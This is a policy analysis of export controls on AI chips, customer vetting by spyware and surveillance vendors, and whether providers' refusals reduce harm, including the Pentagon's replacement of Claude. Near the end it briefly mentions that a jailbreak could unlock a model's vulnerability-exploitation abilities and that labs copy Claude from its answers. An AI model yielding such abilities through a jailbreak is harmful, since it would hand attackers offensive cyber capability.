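A company that could not buy advanced chips could still legally rent them. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. By February 2026, remote access had become one of the easiest ways for restricted companies to get computing power, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews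 China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August US officials were mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. The rule applies wherever the data centre is. Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

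The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already served them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

BIS calls this an end-use control, but the use it restricts is serving a category of customer. The chip supplier needs a licence if a Chinese hospital chain rents a large cluster to read X-rays. This rule does not cover a Swiss company renting the same cluster to design missiles, though other rules might.

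The licence requirement has one exception based on the customer's purpose. It does not cover commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. But the same chips can do both exempt and restricted work. Alibaba, for example, runs online shops and also develops the Qwen language models, so a data centre relying on the exception would have to establish what Alibaba was doing with its share of the machines. For such customers, the exception requires the monitoring that an ownership test is supposed to avoid.

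A startup could also move its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore. BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries, which might reveal the startup's history. But the licence requirement depends on where a company's headquarters and ultimate parent are located, so a startup with no parent might fall outside it.

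*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out another gap: a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The new rule applies when chips are exported or change hands overseas, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access, has passed the House of Representatives but is not law.

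The second part of the rule depends on destination. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert them. Shipments to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply a university in São Paulo but not an American cloud company in the same city, even if neither has ever diverted a chip.

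The rule also removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It deletes category 4E091, which covered the weights of certain AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States now restricts the rental of chips that a Chinese company might use to train a model, but it no longer has an export category specifically for the weights of American models. The government can still act case by case, as it did in June when it suspended foreigners' access to two Claude models.

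### Twelve million units in chips

The rental restriction starts above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. To rate a chip, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. If the chip can work with several lengths, the highest result counts. The table uses the speeds in SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*.

| Nvidia chip | Speed used | Rating per chip | Most chips within the limit | Full eight-chip servers |
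|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 757 | 94 |
| B200 | 9,000 at 4 bits | 36,000 | 333 | 41 |
| B300 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 54,000 | 222 | 27 |

The limit allows only a small installation by the standards of leading AI developers. xAI's Colossus site alone had 150,000 H100s in June 2025, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). That is about 200 times the limit. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run an ordinary business application or train a modest model.

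The B300's rating may overstate its value for training. It is rated higher than the B200 because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, but IFP found in December 2025 that most leading developers still trained at 8 bits, where the two chips are equally fast. Fewer chips also fit under the limit with each faster generation, unless BIS raises it.

Fixed limits encourage people to design around them. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) shows that an earlier rule restricted some chips rated 2,400 or higher, which equals 150 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Nvidia's H20, made for China, runs at 148 trillion, for a rating of 2,368.

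Customers could do something similar with rentals. The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that share work as one system, so a company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence. This would be less convenient, because training one large model across separate sites is difficult. Morrison Foerster advises operators of several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

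### Megaspeed and the missing chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, rented out Nvidia chips on a scale far above the new limit. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that it imported at least 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

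Megaspeed passed that ownership test on paper. But Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. A lender in that position may control a company without owning any shares, and an ownership percentage would not show that control.

US officials also suspect that some of the chips went to China. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the missing chips do not prove it.

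US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company in that case reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity when Thailand had only a few hundred. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to charges over an alleged smuggling operation. Grunewald notes that in most known cases an obscure company ordered far more chips than its business seemed to need, and got them. An order like that is one of the oldest red flags, so the sellers failed mainly by not acting on it.

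Estimates of how many restricted chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. People who know a former Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, some of which may have been Megaspeed's. SemiAnalysis gives a much higher total of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, first published in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to as many as 1.5 million chips, assuming one kilowatt each. If each chip needs two kilowatts once cooling and networking are included, the number falls to 750,000.

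SemiAnalysis relies partly on private data that outsiders cannot check, but some of its evidence is public. China's customs records show 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese-made server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that need no licence, but shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged 350,000 to 450,000 a unit, which Nanos and colleagues consider too high for anything but AI hardware. This is strong evidence that expensive servers reach China indirectly, though trade statistics cannot show which shipments were illegal.

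### Whether the controls slowed China

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, the controls failed to block much of the supply, and better enforcement could make a large difference.

The best evidence that the controls still had an effect is that China remained short of AI chips. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that China's own chip output would reach only 1–4% of US production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. Chinese developers trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips, partly because Huawei's were less reliable. IFP projected that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI computing power as China in 2026. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would have cut that ratio to less than seven.

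Smuggling has since made the larger of these projections unrealistic, but the projections still suggest that a leaky restriction can matter when the buyer has no good substitute. The licensed trade has also stayed small. In March IFP (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow up to a million chips, about four times what China could make in a year. Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November. US licensing may not be the only reason, because Chinese regulators have also blocked some American chips to help domestic manufacturers.

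None of this shows how many months the controls delayed Chinese developers. Moonshot still produced a model strong enough to worry US officials, and nobody can observe what the company would have built with unlimited chips.

The November rule immediately affected companies that operate openly. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that business was probably harmless, and the total leaves out any deals that smugglers cancelled, because they would not have reported them.

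### China's draft list

China has proposed controls that differ by how a company supplies a model overseas. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas but not to offer access to it through a website, app or programming interface.

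Under the draft, whether a Chinese developer needs a licence depends on whether the restricted technology leaves China, regardless of who the customer is or what they use it for. The developer would need a licence to install a restricted model in a Brazilian hospital, but could use the same model to answer a foreign army's questions from servers in Shanghai without one. This would protect Chinese know-how, but it seems poorly suited to preventing misuse, which was one of the ministry's stated aims.

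The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licences for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### From chips to hosted models

Several lessons from chip export controls apply to AI providers. New companies are formed faster than a list of names can be updated, and buyers can use loans or nominees to get around an ownership test. Providers can also look for a red flag that chip sellers often ignored, which is a small customer, such as a two-person company, buying far more than it seems to need. Large, visible businesses respond quickly to legal risk, which supports the claim that exclusions deter them.

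The biggest difference between selling chips and hosting a model is that the host can cut off a customer later. A provider that hosts its own model can close an account within hours, so it can admit some doubtful customers and watch them. A chip seller can refuse a customer only before the sale. The May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Rented chips fall in between, because the data centre can cut off its tenant but BIS can only put pressure on the data centre. Under the November rule, existing operators who do not get a licence risk "future export restrictions".

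Chips are also easier to control than hosted models. Each chip is in a single place, and Nvidia could send people to warehouses to count them. Megaspeed's chips cost an average of about $34,000 each, so losing a shipment is expensive. Accounts are much cheaper to replace and a model's answers are much easier to pass on, so excluded users will probably gain access to hosted models faster than they have to chips.

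A limit on volume also works only against harms that require heavy use. Training a large model takes hundreds of chips or more for weeks, and Chinese laboratories needed millions of exchanges to copy one from its answers, so a provider or a government can look for customers with that much use. Someone who wants help making a virus more dangerous might need only a few good answers, and any limit loose enough for ordinary customers would allow those.

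## Whether vetted buyers of surveillance tools kept to permitted uses

Makers of spyware and police technology restricted access by both customer category and permitted use long before AI companies did. They sell only to governments they have vetted, and only for stated purposes, such as investigating crime and terrorism. If a customer's category reliably predicted its conduct, few of these buyers would have broken their promises about how they would use the tools.

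### NSO Group

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that secretly copies a phone's messages and can switch on its microphone. It sells Pegasus only to government agencies. Customers must promise not to use it to violate human rights and to report any potential misuse immediately, according to a company statement. The company assesses each country's human rights risks before a sale. Export authorities in Israel, Bulgaria and Cyprus also regulate its sales, according to the company's *NSO Transparency Report*.

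By the time of that report, NSO had refused more than $300 million of sales on human rights grounds. It later said that it had suspended or terminated six government customers in 2022 and 2023. NSO had reported 60 customers in 2021. If that number stayed about the same, it acted against roughly one in ten over those two years, all of whom had passed its vetting. In 2024 it opened three investigations, after which it dropped one customer and imposed training and monitoring on another.

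In its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023), NSO Group credited its compliance work with a significant fall in reports of misuse. Outsiders cannot check this because NSO does not name the customers it drops. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) noted in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims amid its push to enter* that the company's January 2026 report did not even give the number of customers it had investigated or cut off.

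Outside investigations have produced strong evidence of misuse. In 2019 WhatsApp discovered that someone had exploited a flaw in its app to send Pegasus to about 1,400 users, including journalists, human rights activists and dissidents, according to Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*. In February 2025 Amnesty International found that someone had targeted two Serbian journalists with Pegasus, the third time in two years that it had documented such attacks on Serbian civil society, The Record reported. NSO's alleged connection to the 2018 murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi is more disputed. Researchers linked Pegasus to the phones of people close to him, but NSO denies that its technology had anything to do with the killing.

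The US Commerce Department added NSO and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, to the Entity List in November 2021, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). This in effect excluded a vendor because of what its approved customers had done.

WhatsApp also sued NSO, which argued unsuccessfully that it shared the immunity of the governments it worked for. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable for hacking WhatsApp's users. A jury then ordered it to pay more than $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages, according to SecurityWeek. In October 2025 Hamilton capped the punitive damages at nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. She wrote that courts had seen too few such cases to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious", according to Scroll's *US court bans NSO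 Group from using spyware to target WhatsApp users*. She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users. NSO has appealed the liability ruling, the damages and the ban, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

The judgment concerned NSO's intrusion into WhatsApp, which could have been unlawful even if every target had been a drug trafficker. It therefore does not settle whether NSO's customers broke their contracts.

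In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. An investigator at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had found 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO test accounts. WhatsApp withheld details of how it found them, because publishing those details would help spyware companies avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton ruled that the remaining evidence was not clear and convincing, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. Two weeks earlier, a federal court in California dismissed a separate suit against NSO by journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organisation whose staff were Pegasus victims. Their lawyers plan to appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

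### Paragon

Paragon Solutions, founded in Israel and now American-owned, has a narrower customer rule. It licenses its Graphite spyware to "a select group of global democracies", principally the United States and its allies, and prohibits them from targeting journalists, according to TechRadar's *Israeli spyware company confirms US government and friends are customers*. TechNadu's *Paragon Spyware Maker Confirms Selling to the US Government and Allied Nations* reports that Paragon's executive chairman, John Fleming, avoided questions about which countries count as democracies and how the company enforces its terms.

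In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that they had been targeted with Paragon's Graphite spyware. Seven were in Italy, according to the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware*. They included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage.it, and two founders of a group that rescues migrants at sea. In June Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed attacks on Cancellato's colleague Ciro Pellegrino and another European journalist. Its report *Graphite Caught* concluded that one Paragon customer was behind both, because spyware companies normally give each customer its own servers. The report did not name the customer.

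Italy's parliamentary committee on intelligence, COPASIR, confirmed that the intelligence services had used tools including Graphite against activists, but said they had done so legally, in matters of irregular immigration and national security. It also said the services had not spied on Cancellato, according to *US-backed Israeli company's spyware used to target European journalists, Citizen Lab finds*. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) criticised the committee for relying on what it saw on a screen instead of a forensic audit.

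Italian prosecutors confirmed in March 2026 that someone had hacked Cancellato's phone, but they still did not know who, according to Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026). They found no evidence against the domestic intelligence agency, but noted that three phones, including his, were attacked in the early hours of the same day, perhaps in one campaign (Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of ‘ethical spyware’*). A foreign agency could also have been responsible, because COPASIR reported that Paragon's contracts did not prohibit targeting Italian phone numbers.

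Paragon and the Italian authorities disagree about how their contracts ended. Paragon says it offered to help check whether anyone had used its system against the journalist, and terminated the contracts when Italy declined. COPASIR says the agencies had already suspended the service and then decided to end it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *What is the Paragon case and what is happening*. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2025) reported in *Can an ‘ethical’ spyware maker justify providing its tech to ICE?* that Paragon was the first spyware company to publicly name a customer after misuse. But it had not answered a request from the Italian prosecutors by April 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Paragon is not collaborating with Italian authorities probing spyware attacks, report says*.

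Paragon's offer required the customer's cooperation because the company has no technical way to detect misuse itself. It also cannot directly shut off a customer's access, but its system stops working about 12 hours after updates end, according to Sandvik (2026) in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London*. Paragon can therefore cut off a customer within a day by ending updates, but only after someone else has told it about a problem.

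Paragon's work for the United States has raised similar questions, though no misuse has been proven. In 2024 it signed a $2 million contract with ICE, the US immigration agency. The Biden administration paused the contract to check whether it complied with a 2023 order restricting commercial spyware, and the Trump administration revived it in August 2025. In a letter dated 1 April 2026, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, said he had approved the use of spyware against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers. LAist's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* treated the letter as the first sign that ICE was using Graphite.

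In May, however, the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner. A procurement notice showed that the contract had closed on 20 January. The department would not say whether ICE still had access to Paragon's tools through a third party, according to Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). 404 Media's *We sued ICE to get its spyware contract* reports that when journalists sued for the contract, ICE blacked out most of it, including the objectives. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what ICE did with what Paragon allowed.

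Smalley (2026) reported in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* that Paragon's parent company plans to list on Nasdaq around the end of 2026, which would require it to publish regular financial reports. These reports may reveal large contracts and legal risks, but they rarely identify the people a customer has targeted.

### Cellebrite

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, sells tools that let police unlock a phone they have seized and copy its contents. At least once a year, it reviews the countries it sells to, using indexes of democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and it says its customers must use the tools ethically and lawfully (Cellebrite, 2024). It announced in 2020 that it would stop selling to China and Hong Kong, and in 2021 that it would leave Russia and Belarus.

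Serbia passed these reviews, but in December 2024 Amnesty International alleged that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's tools to break into the phones of journalists and activists and then installed spyware on some of the phones. Serbia's police rejected the report. On 25 February 2025 Cellebrite announced that it had investigated each claim and stopped the "relevant customers" from using its products.

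Cellebrite did not publish its findings, name those customers or say whether other Serbian agencies could still use its products. It also declined to tell TechCrunch whether the suspension was permanent. By then Amnesty had evidence of at least two further cases, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Serbia*. Amnesty wanted to go further and stop all exports of surveillance or phone-forensics technology to Serbia until the country had effective and independent oversight (Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025)).

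Suspending a customer also may not stop it from using equipment it already has. Sandvik noted that Citizen Lab found Russia had used a Cellebrite tool on an activist's phone after the company had cancelled the contract. Cellebrite was then more like a developer whose model anyone can download than one that runs its model on its own servers.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military mainly tested a restriction on use, because Microsoft does not reserve its cloud service, Azure, for approved governments. The company's standard terms forbid customers from storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after employees and journalists raised concerns, Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

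On 6 August the Guardian reported that an Israeli unit had stored Palestinian phone calls on Azure. The unit aimed to collect "a million calls an hour", according to CTech. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with technical help from an outside consultancy (Microsoft, 2025).

The investigators examined Microsoft's contracts, financial records and internal messages, but not the data the unit had stored. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) announced that Microsoft had disabled a set of services for one unit. The company therefore acted on signs of a breach without listening to any calls. It had its contracts and billing records before August, so it might have spotted the problem sooner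 if it had looked.

Microsoft continued to provide the ministry with cybersecurity services. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. An unnamed Israeli security official said the decision had not damaged the military's operational capabilities. The unit had reportedly moved the data out of Microsoft's cloud in early August, weeks before the announcement (GeekWire). The suspension ended Microsoft's role in that work, but there is no public evidence that it reduced surveillance of Palestinians.

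### Facial recognition for American police

Microsoft and Amazon have restricted sales to American police differently, withholding facial recognition while continuing to sell other software to the same departments. Microsoft, Amazon and IBM announced limits on facial recognition in the same week of June 2020, according to New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

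| Company | Who lost access | How long |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | All customers, for general-purpose facial recognition | No end date |
| Amazon | Police, for its Rekognition face-matching service | One year, later "until further notice" |
| Microsoft | US police departments | Until the US has a national law grounded in human rights |

IBM withdrew its product from everyone, so its decision was not a restriction by customer category. Microsoft gave up little with its ban, since it said it had not been selling facial recognition to US police anyway, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins list of companies banning facial recognition sales to US police*. Amazon gave up the most, because police were already using Rekognition. It extended its ban indefinitely in May 2021, according to The Verge's *Amazon extends ban on police use of its facial recognition software*. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft appears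 to have lifted its restriction since.

These bans are easier to apply than a promise to investigate only serious crime, because the provider has to recognise a police department and switch off one feature but doesn't have to judge each investigation. Some cases are still difficult. Marinus Analytics, one of the anti-trafficking groups that kept access to Rekognition (Smart Cities Dive), makes software that helps detectives search for victims. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. Amazon replied that its ban covered face matching in criminal investigations and left police free to use the service for other image analysis, such as finding weapons in a video.

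### Who noticed, and who stayed hidden

Outsiders exposed the best-known misuse of all four vendors' products.

| Vendor | Who raised the alarm | What the vendor could check itself |
|---|---|---|
| NSO | WhatsApp, Amnesty International and other researchers | Says it does not track whom its customers target |
| Paragon | WhatsApp, then Citizen Lab | System logs, if the customer cooperated |
| Cellebrite | Amnesty International | Investigated after Amnesty's report, but did not say how |
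| Microsoft | The Guardian and its reporting partners | Contracts, billing records and internal messages |

The pattern partly reflects which cases become public. Outsiders can't report on a contract they don't know a vendor has ended. NSO dropped several customers without naming them, and it may have caught some of them itself. Still, all four vendors' known responses to these cases followed outside complaints or publicity, which is a poor sign for self-policing.

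Four vendors are also a small sample of a large market. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 connected entities in 42 countries, in spyware alone. Third Way's *Unregulated Spyware's Threat to National Security* warns that the known cases are probably an undercount. The cases became famous because something went wrong. Police who use Graphite to catch a kidnapper may never reveal it, so nobody can count the proper uses either.

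Governments keep much of the remaining evidence secret. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) reports that European victims have spent years in court and received few answers because governments invoke national security. Israel reportedly seized documents from NSO's office to keep them out of the WhatsApp lawsuit. In 2026 Spain's High Court closed its investigation into the use of Pegasus against Spanish politicians, citing Israel's lack of cooperation.

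Vetting did not prevent misuse in these cases, even by customers that had passed human rights reviews. The cases do not show whether democracies misuse surveillance tools less often than other governments. Suppose a vendor has 40 democratic customers and 20 others, and outsiders catch two in each group, so the apparent rates of misuse are 5% and 10%. Victims in a democracy can more easily send their phones to a laboratory or talk to a reporter. If outsiders therefore catch half the offenders in democracies but only a tenth elsewhere, the true rates are 10% and 100%. If they catch the same share in both groups, the second rate is only twice the first, and the customer's type matters much less. No vendor publishes the figures needed to tell which is true.

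## Whether a refused customer simply goes to another supplier

Microsoft's suspension of services to an Israeli intelligence unit may have changed little, because the unit had reportedly moved its data out of Microsoft's cloud weeks earlier. Restrictions on customers and restrictions on uses can both fail this way, since a refusal prevents harm only if the customer does less harm with whatever it uses instead.

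### When refusal makes a difference

Refusal is most likely to matter when the provider's model is much better than the alternatives at the customer's task, when few other suppliers exist, when switching is slow or expensive, or when every supplier follows the same rule. The number of suppliers has a large effect. If three companies could do a job and each has an 80% chance of refusing it, independently of the others, the chance that all three refuse is about 51% (0.8³). With ten companies, the chance that all of them refuse falls to about 11%.

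Suppose an army wants to use the satellite tool for targeting over the next 24 months, and the provider refuses. The army has no tool for *d* months and then buys a substitute that finds a share *s* of the targets the original would have found. The refusal then prevents a fraction (*d* + (24 − *d*)(1 − *s*)) / 24 of the targeting.

| Situation | Months without a tool | Share of targets the substitute finds | Targeting prevented |
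|---|---|---|---|
| An equal rival is ready at once | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| A near-equal rival needs a short changeover | 3 | 90% | 21% |
| A near-equal rival needs a year of approvals | 12 | 90% | 55% |
| Only a much weaker model is available | 3 | 50% | 56% |
| Every supplier refuses | 24 | None | 100% |

Counting the targets a system finds doesn't account for its mistakes. If a refused customer switches to a weaker system that confuses relief trucks with gun crews, the customer might find fewer real targets but kill more civilians, and the refusal would have made things worse.

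### Project Maven after Google

Project Maven continued after Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, had reportedly taken over the work by the end of 2019. Its Maven Smart System now supplies armed forces with intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with US national security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, according to Air Force Times (2026).

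The Google employees who protested feared that software for analysing drone footage would come to help with targeting, and it later did under another supplier. Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person using AI can now do it in four hours. Sankar denied that the AI picks the targets.

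It is unclear whether the handover delayed Maven. Google was one of several companies that could train software to recognise objects in video, and its decision did not stop the others from doing the work.

### The Pentagon without Claude

Claude later became part of Palantir's Maven system, so the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 forced Maven to change suppliers again. Other suppliers were already willing to replace Anthropic. By 19 February, xAI had accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI signed its contract on 27 February.

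Installing a different model takes minutes, but the replacement must pass security reviews and its users must learn where it tends to go wrong. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, worried that staff might trust the new model too much while still learning its faults, checking for Claude's mistakes when the new model made different ones.

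In March, Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told reporters that recertifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because it had made them with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Air Force Times reported that other staff delayed the change because they expected the two sides to settle.

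The changeover took roughly seven months from President Trump's order, less time than Saunders had suggested. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A month later Sankar said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact.

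Unclassified work also had delays. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the GenAI.mil platform in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, 2026), but it arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

Michael and Sankar both had reasons to play down the disruption, and neither gave a total cost in these remarks. Opinions of the models also changed. In March one contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers. By September Michael was saying that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok far faster. Rival models had improved, so any lead Claude had in March may have disappeared before the phase-out ended.

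The next supplier to refuse may have even less effect. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon now wanted several. Generals also began calling small defence AI startups, according to Stone (2026) in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*.

Much of the reported disruption affected work that Anthropic was willing to do, such as searching data and writing code. The Pentagon could have kept Claude for that work and bought another model for the two uses Anthropic refused. Outsiders do not know whether the Pentagon has since used a replacement for either refused use, so they can infer little from the speed of the changeover about how much harm Anthropic's refusal prevented.

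### Customers in China

Domestic suppliers have competed for Chinese customers for years. When OpenAI began blocking connections from China in July 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered free use of their models to developers who switched. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu also release open-weight models (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026).

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A Chinese bank that loses Claude can therefore still automate much of its programming.

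ByteDance and Ant Group reportedly used overseas entities to reach Claude, and researchers in China paid resellers for American models. A company with an equally good domestic model would have little reason to do this, so the substitutes were apparently not good enough for everyone. Laboratories that copy Claude are a special case, because they want its answers as training data.

Refusal also sends the customer's money to a competitor. The June order barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, called the order about the dumbest thing the administration could do if it wanted the United States to beat China in AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

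### What other models could do in June 2026

Anthropic compared Fable 5 with weaker models on the tasks in Amazon's report. One of them, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, matched Fable 5 on both the vulnerabilities and the exploit, and even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit. A foreigner barred from Fable 5 could therefore have downloaded Kimi K2.7 and gotten the same results.

Stamos, who by then worked for an AI security company, supported this finding. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

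The test covered only the behaviour in Amazon's report. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A jailbreak that unlocked those abilities would have given an attacker capabilities that Kimi K2.7 lacks, so keeping that attacker out would have mattered.

### How far open-weight models trail

Several analysts have estimated how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days since closed models first reached the same score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average from the research group Epoch AI and its own calculation. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch, covers only cyber capabilities.

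| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Benchmark score of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Benchmark score of Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Mozilla, citing Epoch AI, September 2026 | Average gap on a general capabilities index | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of the tasks a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model | 6–7 months |

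These gaps are averages or apply to particular models, and a benchmark may not resemble the refused customer's work. Cloutier and colleagues also warn against judging old and new models by one fixed set of tests, because every benchmark suits the models of its time.

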